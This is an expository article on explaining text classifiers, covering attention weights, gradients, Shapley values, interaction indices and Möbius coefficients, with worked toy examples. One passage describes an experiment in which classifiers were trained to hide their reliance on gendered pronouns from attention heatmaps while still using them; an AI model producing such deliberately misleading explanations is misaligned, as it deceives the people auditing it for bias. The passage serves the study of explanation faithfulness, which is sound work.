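# Explaining language models with word tuples and several values per word

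## What does a word-importance explanation say, and what is proposed instead?

A text classifier is a program that sorts a piece of writing into one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or business or world affairs for a news story. Most current classifiers are neural networks. The network first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. After many layers of arithmetic, it produces a score, such as a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive. A reader can't tell from the score alone which words produced it.

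The usual way to explain a language model's output is a heatmap. An explanation method gives each token one number, its attribution, which measures how much the token contributed to the output. A display then colours the words by these numbers, with darker colours for larger ones. This is called a single-score explanation, or in some papers a "univariate" one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, describes one score per token as the most common form of highlighting. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *CafGa* that attribution methods commonly take the single word as their unit.

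### Where the numbers come from

A network with an attention mechanism computes token weights as part of its normal operation. It takes a weighted average of its token representations, and a token's attention weight is its share in that average. Jain and Wallace (2019) studied a simple case in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each position $t$. It scores each vector, converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to one, and classifies the text from the sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Since each token has one weight, the weights can be displayed directly as a heatmap.

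Transformers, the architecture that Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced and that language models now use, complicate this. Every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, turns the results into weights with the softmax function, and averages the value vectors with those weights:

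$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An attention head is one such unit, with its own learned way of making queries, keys and values. A layer runs several heads in parallel and joins their results, which, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), lets the model represent several types of relationship between tokens at once. A word therefore has many attention weights, one for each head in each layer and each token whose new representation draws on that word. Anyone who wants a single number has to average them or pick one.

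Gradients are another source. A gradient measures how fast the output moves when an input changes slightly. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, separate two things that one can get from it. The length of the gradient at a token's embedding gives the model's sensitivity at that position. The dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself gives saliency, the marginal effect of the word that is actually there. Both can fail when the network is so sure of its answer that the gradient flattens to nearly zero. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, gets round this by averaging the gradients at $m$ steps along a straight line from a blank baseline $b$ to the real input $x$:

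$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)\cdot(x_i-b_i)$$

Another way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and see how the output changes. For a text of $n$ words, this takes $n+1$ runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each deletion. Bastings and Filippova point out that a text with a word missing may resemble nothing in the training data, so a drop in the score may have more to do with the unusual input than with the missing word.

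### Masking, Shapley values and surrogate fit

Deleting words one at a time tests each word only in the company of all the others. To see what a word does in other company, one has to mask larger parts of the text. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words and $S$ any subset of them. The masking function is

$$v(S)=f(x_S)-f(x_\varnothing)$$

where $f(x_S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ remain and some neutral filler replaces the rest, and $f(x_\varnothing)$ is its output when filler replaces everything. By construction $v(\varnothing)=0$, and $v(N)$ is the total that an explanation has to divide among the words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the function without the subtraction. That makes no difference to Shapley values, which depend only on differences between values of $v$.

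The choice of filler matters. Sarpong and Commey consider the definition of $v$ often the most consequential choice in this family of methods. One can fill the gaps either without regard to the remaining words or with whatever those words make likely. The two procedures agree only when the features are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, turns $v$ into one number per word. It is the word's average effect over all the orders in which one could add the words to an empty text:

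$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when word $i$ joins the words in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before it. For an invented two-word review, "dreadfully dull", let $v$ measure the push towards "negative". Suppose "dreadfully" alone gives 0.2, "dull" alone gives 0.5, and the two together give 0.9. "Dreadfully" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. "Dull" adds 0.5 or 0.7, so its value is 0.6. The two values sum to 0.9, as they must. However, the words together give 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits that surplus between them, so the values don't show it.

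How much does the split cost? One way to find out is to treat the explanation as a small model in its own right, a surrogate, which predicts the output for a masked text by adding up the scores of the words still present: $\hat v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i$. Surrogate fit is the share of the variation in the real outputs that these predictions reproduce:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\hat v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2}$$

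with $\bar v$ the mean of $v$ over the masked texts in the test. For "dreadfully dull" the surrogate is right about the empty text and the full one and off by 0.1 on each single word, which gives an $R^2$ of about 0.96. The figure depends on which masked texts one includes and how heavily each counts, so two values of $R^2$ are comparable only when those choices match. The additive surrogate is also closer to the Shapley value than it may look: Sarpong and Commey list among the known equivalences that a suitably weighted linear regression on masked inputs yields exactly the Shapley values.

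### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model computes) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, in *Is Attention Explanation?*, describe an experiment in which the two diverged. Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on gender-biased data, so that the predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns, and penalised attention on those words during training. The pronouns disappeared from the attention heatmap, but the models kept using them. A user who looked at the heatmap would have wrongly concluded that the model was unbiased.

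Surrogate fit concerns faithfulness. It is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity, the degree to which an explanation can mimic the model's decisions. But it covers only outputs, so a surrogate could match every output while the network reached its answers in a quite different way. Jacovi and Goldberg also identify, but do not endorse, the assumption heatmaps depend on, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. In terms of the masking function, this means that the effects of words are additive.

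### The dispute over attention

Attention heatmaps almost inevitably look plausible, and by 2019 many papers had presented them as insight into how a model works. Jain and Wallace tested this. They reasoned that if attention shows importance, it should rank words much as gradients and deletion do, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently in their recurrent networks. On a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 identical ones, attention and gradients correlated at about 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and at only 0.08 to 0.13 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. For one negative review, the trained network had put much of its weight on "waste", but they found other weights, with the emphasis on "was", that left the output at 0.01. The exceptions were mainly hospital notes that the model had labelled as showing diabetes, where a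 few words seem to determine the prediction. Their explanation for these failures was that each $h_t$ already carries information from other words when the network weighs it, so a weight on position $t$ is not really a weight on word $t$. In a simpler network that encodes each word separately, the correlation on IMDb rose to about 0.65.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the experiment with swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention scores separately for each text, in a network whose other parts had learned to work with the original scores. Nobody had shown that a properly trained model would behave like that. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not refute the first, because attention offers only one of several possible explanations. They ran four tests. Replacing attention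 with equal weights hardly hurt accuracy on news stories, so those datasets could not settle the question. Retraining with eight random seeds showed how much attention normally varies. In the third test, they gave the learned weights to a simple network that sees every word in isolation. On the diabetes notes, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.753, against 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from the fourth test. In that test, they trained whole networks to predict like the original while distributing attention differently. This worked, although the attention changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

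The test both sides accepted, comparing attention with gradients, has held up worst. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compared attention with five newer attribution methods and found that no two of them correlated strongly on a transformer. Disagreement with gradients is therefore weak evidence against attention in particular, and the paper recommended dropping the comparison as a test. The caution about reading attention as *the* reason for a prediction still holds, since Wiegreffe and Pinter's own trained adversaries support it.

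Bastings and Filippova thought the argument was somewhat beside the point. If a developer wants to know which tokens mattered, gradient, propagation and deletion methods are designed for that goal and usually take in the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention reflects one step in the middle. They recommended these methods but conceded that a bag of per-token weights is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". They wrote that marking dependencies between important words could loosen the limits a little.

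### Two ways to say more

One proposal is to score groups of words as well as single words. A word tuple, or $t$-tuple, is a set of $t$ words that receives a single score; despite the name, most methods ignore the order of the words. A higher-order explanation contains such scores, and its order is the size of the largest tuple it may score. The scores are meant to capture interaction, the part of the words' joint effect that their separate effects don't account for. "Dreadfully dull" would get 0.2 for the first word, 0.5 for the second and a further 0.2 for the pair, and with those three numbers the surrogate matches the model exactly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) argues that this is useful in practice because a decision may rest on one word, on either of two interchangeable words, or on two words that work only together, and a user who knows which can tell what sort of edit would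 overturn it. The drawback is that explanations get longer, since a twenty-word sentence has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

The other proposal keeps the single word as the unit but gives it several values, for instance one attention weight per head, or one number for how strongly the model weighs the word and another for the class the word supports. Several values for "dull" can separate the word's different roles, but none of them is defined as the joint effect of "dull" and "dreadfully". Bastings and Filippova also say in the same passage that one can hardly hope to understand fully why a deep network made a prediction by looking only at input tokens, and this limit applies to both proposals.

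Neither idea has a clear inventor, and neither seems to have come out of the 2019 exchange. Jain and Wallace ended by hoping for better-designed attention mechanisms, and Wiegreffe and Pinter ended by recommending their tests. Scores for groups have roots in game theory. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) cites a 1999 paper by Grabisch and Roubens among its sources for interaction versions of the Shapley value, and describes earlier work as mainly exploring interactions between "tuples of tokens". Bastings and Filippova had in mind the dependencies studied by Janizek and colleagues, who extended integrated gradients to pairs of words in *Explaining Explanations* (2020) and tried it on a sentiment classifier. Janizek and colleagues found some of the pair scores odd and suspected, among other causes, effects that involve more than two words.

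The vocabulary comes from several sources. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, use "higher-order" only for three or more features, though the term is also used for pairs. Ballestero Ribó, in a master's thesis on hate-speech detection, uses the phrase "high-order explanation methods". Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, contrast "univariate" and "bivariate" explanations. Their pair scores have a direction, because one word may influence a second differently from how the second influences the first.

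There is less earlier work on giving each word several values. In a 2020 study, as Bibal and colleagues describe it, Sun and Lu examined each token using an attention score and a polarity score, and used the two to explain why predictions can stay stable while attention weights change. However, a word's polarity score is the same in every text. *Multichannel CNN with Attention for Text Classification* (2020) gave each word a separate weight for every dimension of its vector. In its motivating example, one dimension of "Harvard University" might encode America and another Massachusetts, and which of them matters depends on the question. But the paper used these weights to build a classifier and does not appear to claim that the weights explain its predictions. The multiple heads of a transformer seem an obvious source of several values per word, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*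 (2024) analyses a small sentiment model whose output is the average of its heads' contributions. Yet when Bibal and colleagues reviewed the attention debate, they could point to only a few studies that had examined attention as explanation with more than one head.

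## What is lost when each word gets one number?

Suppose that a sentiment classifier reads the phrase "not bad". Each word on its own pushes the output towards "negative", and the two together push it towards "positive". With invented figures, where positive numbers stand for a positive review, the masking function might be

$$v(\text{not})=-1,\qquad v(\text{bad})=-2,\qquad v(\text{not, bad})=+1$$

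If the words didn't interact, the phrase would come to −3. It comes to +1, so the interaction adds 4, more than either word contributes alone.

The Shapley value averages a word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Not" changes the output by −1 when it comes first and by 1 − (−2) = 3 when it joins "bad", so its value is 1. "Bad" changes the output by −2 when it comes first and by 1 − (−1) = 2 when it joins "not", so the two effects cancel and its value is 0. A heatmap would show "not" as mildly positive and leave "bad" uncoloured, even though adding "bad" moves the output by two points in either order.

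Removing one word at a time from the full phrase gives 3 for "not" and 2 for "bad". These numbers reflect that the positive verdict needs both words, but they make "bad" look positive. They also add up to 5 when the output is 1, because each word gets credit for the whole interaction.

### Different models, same scores

Now take a second classifier, with $v(\text{not})=1$, $v(\text{bad})=0$ and $v(\text{not, bad})=1$. It is purely additive. For this classifier "not" is a word of praise and "bad" is filler, which is a strange way to read English, but its Shapley values are also 1 and 0. Someone who has only the scores can't tell the two classifiers apart, even though they give "not" on its own opposite signs. There are infinitely many other candidates, too. For any number $c$, the model

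$$v(\text{not})=1-\tfrac{c}{2},\qquad v(\text{bad})=-\tfrac{c}{2},\qquad v(\text{not, bad})=1$$

has an interaction of size $c$ and Shapley values of 1 and 0. Setting $c=0$ gives the additive classifier and $c=4$ gives the first one.

The same thing happens in longer texts, and Sarpong and Commey give the reason in their sketch of the proof of Shapley's theorem. Any masking function on $n$ words can be written as a sum of pieces, one for each non-empty set of words, and the Shapley value divides each piece equally among the words in its set. A twenty-word sentence has 1,048,575 such pieces but its explanation has only twenty numbers, and an explanation that short has to lose some information. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018), which also uses "not" as its example, presents the averaging as necessary to get a "simple scalar measure" for a word whose effect depends on which other words are present.

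Surrogate fit, measured by $R^2$, does distinguish the two classifiers. Adding the scores 1 and 0 reproduces the additive classifier exactly, so its $R^2$ is 1. For the first classifier, the same scores are off by 2 on each text that keeps only one word, and $R^2$ over the four possible masked texts is −0.6. A negative $R^2$ means the explanation predicts the outputs worse than always guessing their average. Reporting $R^2$ with a heatmap would at least warn readers when the scores fit poorly.

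### Words that cancel and words that duplicate each other

In "not bad" one of the words still gets a nonzero score, but sometimes neither word does. A classifier that detects customer complaints might treat "never" and "fails" as signs of a complaint when they appear separately, but "never fails" as a compliment. If $v(1)=v(2)=1$ and $v(1,2)=0$, each word adds 1 to the output when it is added first and subtracts 1 when it is added second, so both Shapley values are zero. These are the same scores the words would get from a classifier that ignores them both, even though this classifier's output depends entirely on whether exactly one of them is present.

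Words can also duplicate each other. If either of two insults is enough for a "negative" verdict, each gets a Shapley value of ½. Each also gets ½ if the verdict needs both insults, or if each insult contributes half. The table compares these cases, and its last column shows how well the Shapley values fit over the four masked texts.

| Invented model | First word alone | Second word alone | Both | Shapley values | Removal scores | $R^2$ |
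|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not bad" | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | −0.6 |
| Its additive twin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both words needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Either word enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| Half each | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Either but not both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1 |
| Neither word used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | undefined |

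In the table, removal scores differ wherever the Shapley values coincide, but this advantage is mostly due to there being only two words. Removing one word from a two-word text leaves the other word alone, so the removal test covers every masked text. With three words it no longer does. Suppose a review contains three insults, and one model calls it negative as long as at least one remains, while another requires at least two. Removing any single insult changes neither verdict, so all the removal scores are 0, and all the Shapley values are ⅓ by symmetry. Yet a writer who wanted to change the verdict would have to cut all three insults for the first model and only two for the second.

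A removal score of zero can mislead when the word matters. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, describe a loan applicant with a low income and a high debt. Changing either one alone might not get the loan approved, but it would be unreasonable to claim that neither affected the decision.

*Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* shows the same pattern in a trained network. A recurrent network classified the text "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. SHAP, a widely used method from 2017 for estimating Shapley values, picked out "awful", "worst" and "surprisingly" as the influential words, with "surprisingly" counting towards a positive classification. Masoomi and colleagues then computed each word's influence given that another word was present, which revealed dependencies that the single scores don't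 show. When "worst" was present, neither "surprisingly" nor "awful" had any influence. "Worst" also had no influence when "awful" was present, so those two words were interchangeable.

Scoring pairs would separate all the models in the table, but the same problem can occur with groups of three. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study a function of three yes-or-no inputs whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are "yes". They replace absent inputs with random ones. Knowing only one or two inputs then doesn't help predict the output, because any missing input can flip it, so only all three together have an effect. Some methods for scoring pairs give every pair a zero. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give each a score of plus or minus ¼, although no pair has an effect on its own. Aghilar and colleagues present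 this as an exact failure on one small function, not a proof that pair scores always fail.

### A positive review with negative words

Patel and colleagues also give the closest case to the invented "not bad". A reviewer on IMDB admits that a science-fiction film isn't the greatest, "but it is not a bad movie". BERT, a 2018 transformer used here as a sentiment classifier, correctly labelled the review positive. They explained that label with LIME, a 2016 method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one text and uses the coefficients as word scores. According to the paper's introduction, LIME gave both "not" and "bad" strongly negative scores, although removing either word would have changed the label to negative. The scores would lead a reader to think that BERT labelled the review positive despite the phrase, when the phrase was actually the reason for the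 label.

The paper contradicts itself about this review. In its appendix, LIME gives "not" a strong *positive* weight and "bad" very little. The two negative scores in the other version happen to follow the same pattern as the invented phrase's words scored alone (−1 and −2), while the appendix's scores follow the pattern of its Shapley values (1 and 0). So it isn't clear which error LIME made, but in both versions the scores fail to show that the two words work as a unit. When Patel and colleagues also scored pairs, using the Banzhaf interaction index, the pair got a strong positive score and each word by itself only a weak one. They picked this review as an illustration, so it can't show how common the problem is.

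### When the score depends on the wiring

The Shapley value and the removal score depend only on the model's outputs, so two networks that always give the same outputs get the same scores. This property is called implementation invariance. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead passes the output score backwards through the network. At each step, it divides the amount that arrives among the inputs to that step, so the total stays the same. LRP needs only one backward pass, so it takes much less computation than removing words one by one.

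*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines AttnLRP, a recent version of LRP for transformers. Where the network multiplies two quantities, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The paper's counterexample is the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. One network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$. Working backwards from the output, AttnLRP gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which splits into 6 and 6, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. The other network computes the same function as $x_1(x_2x_3)$, and its inputs get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero, so the removal score is 24 for every input in both networks.

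What makes this product awkward is that it consists of nothing but interaction. With zero as the filler, no input and no pair of inputs has any effect until the third arrives, so there is no separate contribution to hand out. A single score of 24 for the triple would be correct for both networks. Dividing the 24 among three inputs takes a convention, and AttnLRP's convention follows the brackets. (The Shapley value would give 8 to each.)

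Attention multiplies queries, keys and values, but applies the softmax function partway through, so the multiplications can't simply be regrouped. To test for the flaw in a real network, You, Zeng and colleagues therefore trained two small attention networks without softmax to recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at 0.79, whereas integrated gradients and removal scores agreed perfectly. This confirms the flaw outside the toy example, but it is still only suspected in standard transformers.

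For BERT on short film-review sentences, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with removal scores. An older variant, which sends no relevance through the attention weights, reached 0.52. On full-length IMDB reviews the two were almost level, at 0.25 and 0.26. These correlations are not a straightforward measure of faithfulness, because removal scores have the problems described above.

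Products cause trouble for every method that gives one score per input. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) considers functions that add two overlapping products, and uses single scores to predict the effect of inserting each subset of the features. It proves a lower bound on the total error of any such list of scores, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of features. With one score per group of features, and as many groups as there are products, the error is zero. The proof establishes that single scores can't be exact for such functions. However, the total error grows exponentially only because it is summed over all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features. Scoring every feature zero already keeps the total to $2\cdot 2^{d/3}$, so the average error per subset shrinks as $d$ grows.

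### Whose weight is it?

Attention weights have a further problem that doesn't depend on how an interaction is divided. As Jain and Wallace pointed out, the network applies these weights to representations that already carry information from other words, so the weight on "not" may partly be a weight on information from "bad".

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, add that training a classifier doesn't require the representation at a position to preserve the word there. The network can discard whatever doesn't help it choose a category. They tried several ways of tying each representation to its word, such as penalizing the distance between the representation and the word's embedding, or adding the task of guessing masked words. They concluded that attention could then give a faithful account of the recurrent networks they studied.

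Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested how much the weights matter to the decision. They trained classifiers to sort questions by topic and to predict the ratings of reviews. Then they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted category changed. The test was lenient because it removed representations instead of the words themselves, which ignores any mixing that has already happened. In networks that spread attention over sentences, usually ten or fewer, they removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a random one. For 84 to 90 per cent of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. When only one removal changed it, that was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights carried some information. Serrano and Smith suspected that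 decisions rarely changed partly because documents repeat information. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to identify the topic.

They then kept removing items, starting from the highest weight, until the decision flipped. In recurrent networks with attention over individual words, they often had to remove a large share of a text that could run to hundreds of tokens. In some combinations of network and dataset, the median document kept its category until all or nearly all of its items were gone. An explanation that needs hundreds of words to account for one decision isn't of much use, however the words are ranked. In every network that mixed context into its representations, ranking by gradients flipped the decision sooner than ranking by attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse.

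The most informative comparison was between networks that mixed context to different degrees. When each representation drew only on a word's near neighbours, decisions flipped after far fewer items were removed than in the recurrent networks. With no mixing, the share of items that had to be removed fell sharply, and attention ranked them about as well as gradients did, or better. Much of the trouble therefore comes from mixing context, which transformers do in every layer. However, Serrano and Smith didn't test transformers, and they warned that other forms of attention might behave differently.

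### When one number is enough

Single scores lose nothing when the model is additive. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this for generalized additive models without interactions, which give each feature its own curve, of any shape, and add up the results. A simple example is a bag-of-words classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word. Shapley values recover each feature's contribution to such a model exactly. This holds even when the features are strongly correlated, if one fills in the values of removed features without regard to the remaining ones.

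Whether two words interact can depend on which output one explains. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. Suppose two words each add 2 to log-odds that start at zero. The probability is 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both. The words don't interact on the log-odds scale, but they have an interaction of −0.28 on the probability scale because probabilities can't exceed 1. Someone who masks words and records probabilities may therefore find interactions that a change of scale would remove.

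A model doesn't have to be additive everywhere for single scores to be exact on a particular text. They may be exact for one review and badly wrong for the next, depending on whether interactions affect the model's output on each. The obvious check is surrogate fit. A finer one is the Shapley residual of Kumar and colleagues, which measures how far a masking function departs from what the Shapley values assume. According to *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024), calculating it exactly for a language model requires a prohibitive amount of computation. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income from census data relied on interactions of very high order, even though it had only a handful of inputs.

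Single scores may also be enough when a model does have interactions, depending on the question. The Shapley value is a strong choice for dividing the total among the words. It is the only rule that always distributes the full amount, treats interchangeable words alike, gives nothing to a word that never changes the output, and gives a sum of masking functions the sum of their separate scores. But it may not predict the effect of an edit. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $f=x_1+2x_2x_3$, where every input equals 1 and has an average of zero. All three inputs get the same Shapley value, which is reasonable as a division of credit, but changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$.

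A short list of words is also much easier to read than a list of pairs, and it may be enough for a developer to notice that a classifier relies on a name or a pronoun. The list is then a reason to investigate, but it would be risky to treat it as the finding. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for reasonably flexible models, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including whether it uses a spurious feature. This doesn't mean that the methods usually fail. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then, where possible, running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, to find out whether a review is still classified as positive without the word "bad", one can delete the word and run the classifier again.

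## How is a score assigned to a tuple of words?

The smallest tuple is a pair. To score words $i$ and $j$ together, one takes the effect of adding both to an empty text and subtracts the effect of adding each alone. What remains is

$$v(ij)-v(i)-v(j)+v(\varnothing)$$

For "not bad", the made-up outputs from earlier give $1-(-1)-(-2)+0=4$. The score measures how much either word changes the effect of the other, so it has no direction. A positive score means the words do more together than separately, and a negative one usually means they duplicate each other. For example, two insults get $1-1-1+0=-1$ if either alone is enough for a "negative" verdict.

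For three words, one also has to subtract whatever the pairs inside the triple explain. The result is an alternating sum over all the subsets:

$$a(ijk)=v(ijk)-v(ij)-v(ik)-v(jk)+v(i)+v(j)+v(k)-v(\varnothing)$$

The pattern continues for a tuple $S$ of any size:

$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

This is the Möbius coefficient of $S$, the pure joint effect of its words once the effects of all smaller subsets are out of the way. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. The coefficients keep all the information in the masking function, because adding up those of the tuples inside a masked text gives back its output:

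$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}a(T)$$

"Not bad" has the coefficients −1, −2 and +4, which add up to the output of +1.

The coefficients also distinguish the two models of a review with three insults, which had identical removal scores and Shapley values. If any one insult is enough for a negative verdict, each word has a coefficient of 1, each pair −1 and the triple 1. If the verdict takes two insults, each word has a coefficient of 0, each pair 1 and the triple −2. The −2 is needed because the three pairs add up to 3 while the output is 1, even though nothing in the second model counts against a negative verdict. A coefficient is a correction to the prediction from the smaller tuples, so it has to be interpreted together with their coefficients.

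Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that no other complete account meets four conditions. First, the scores must add up to the change in output between the empty and the full text. Second, a tuple that contains a word the model ignores must score zero. Third, a tuple must score zero if its words make no difference while everything else is masked. Fourth, adding a component to the model must not change a tuple's score if the tuple scores zero in that component. Fourier coefficients are also a complete decomposition, but they break the third condition. The choice of scores is therefore largely settled as long as an explanation may score every tuple.

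### Why a limit on tuple size forces a choice

A million coefficients are too many to read, so an explanation has a maximum order $k$. At order 2, a twenty-word sentence needs 210 scores, one for each word and each pair. The obvious way to get them is to keep the Möbius coefficients for single words and pairs and discard the rest.

Leaving out the coefficients of larger tuples can make the total badly wrong. For example, a review might contain ten insults, any one of which is enough for a negative verdict. Each word has a coefficient of 1 and each of the 45 pairs has −1, so they sum to $10-45=-35$, while the output is 1. The coefficients of the larger tuples, which alternate in sign, would have made up the difference. A usable explanation therefore has to fold the larger interactions into the scores of smaller tuples, and methods differ in how they do this. At order 1, the ordinary Shapley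 value does it by splitting each interaction equally among its words.

Game theorists narrowed down the options by writing down axioms, conditions that any reasonable score should meet. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, begin with three that extend conditions behind the Shapley value. Linearity (a sum of masking functions gets the sum of their scores) and symmetry (interchangeable words score alike) carry over to tuples. The dummy axiom says that a word which always adds the same amount gets that amount as its own score and interacts with nothing. They prove that every index with these properties is a weighted sum of joint effects measured in different contexts. If $C$ is a set of words outside the tuple $S$, the joint effect of $S$ in the presence of $C$ is

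$$\Delta_S v(C)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(C\cup L)$$

The weight of each context can depend only on the sizes of the sets involved. The Möbius coefficient puts all its weight on the empty context, so it describes the words' effect when the rest of the text is removed. The indices below also include other contexts, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give each one.

### Four indices

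The *Shapley interaction index* extends the Shapley value. For a text of $n$ words and a tuple of $s$, it is

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S)=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|C|!\,(n-s-|C|)!}{(n-s+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(C)$$

One can picture the score as the result of gluing the tuple's words into a single unit, adding this unit and the remaining words to the text in random order, and recording the joint effect when the unit is added. Guillermo Owen defined the version for pairs in 1972. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, two other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later. Grabisch and Roubens, apparently unaware of Owen's index, wrote that as far as they knew nobody in cooperative game theory had considered interaction.

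They added two axioms to single out this index. Efficiency requires the single-word scores to sum to the full output, which makes them Shapley values. The recursive axiom then determines the scores of larger tuples: the interaction in $S$ equals the interaction among all its words except $j$ when $j$ is always present, minus their interaction when $j$ is always absent. For a pair, this means that the value of the two words merged into one must equal the sum of their values, each taken in the other's absence, plus their interaction.

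The *Banzhaf interaction index* gives every context the same weight:

$$I_{\text{B}}(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-s}}\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S v(C)$$

The Banzhaf interaction index keeps the recursive axiom but replaces efficiency with 2-efficiency, under which the scores of two words must add up to the score they would get as one merged word. Patel and colleagues derive the same index without the recursive axiom. They require symmetry, 2-efficiency in tuples of every size, and that the score of the tuple of all the words equal its Möbius coefficient. They also require monotonicity, which means that if a tuple's joint effect is at least as large in one model as in another in every context, and larger in some, its score must be larger in the first model.

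Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, want all the scores, singles and tuples together, to sum to the output. Their index depends on the order $k$ that one chooses:

$$I_{\text{ST}}(S)=\begin{cases}\Delta_S v(\varnothing)=a(S) & \text{if } s<k\\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus S}\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}\Delta_S v(C) & \text{if } s=k\end{cases}$$

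The *Shapley-Taylor index* gives each tuple below the maximum size its plain Möbius coefficient and distributes the coefficients of larger sets among the tuples of the maximum size. It satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency in this wider sense, plus an axiom of its own called interaction distribution. Under this axiom, if a model's output consists only of the joint effect of a set of words, a smaller tuple inside that set can receive part of the effect only if it has the maximum size.

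*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) keeps the same four axioms but replaces interaction distribution with the requirement that the scores be the best possible approximation of the model. The section on polynomials below defines this requirement precisely.

All four indices take a tuple's own Möbius coefficient and add some share of the coefficient of every larger set that contains it:

$$I(S)=a(S)+\sum_{T\supsetneq S}q(S,T)\,a(T)$$

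With $t$ for the size of the larger set, the shares are as follows.

| Index | Share $q(S,T)$ of a larger interaction | Axioms besides linearity, dummy and symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | $\dfrac{1}{t-s+1}$ | Recursive; efficiency for single words |
| Banzhaf interaction | $\dfrac{1}{2^{\,t-s}}$ | Recursive; 2-efficiency |
| Shapley-Taylor | $0$ if $s<k$; $1\big/\binom{t}{k}$ if $s=k$ | Efficiency for all scores; interaction distribution |
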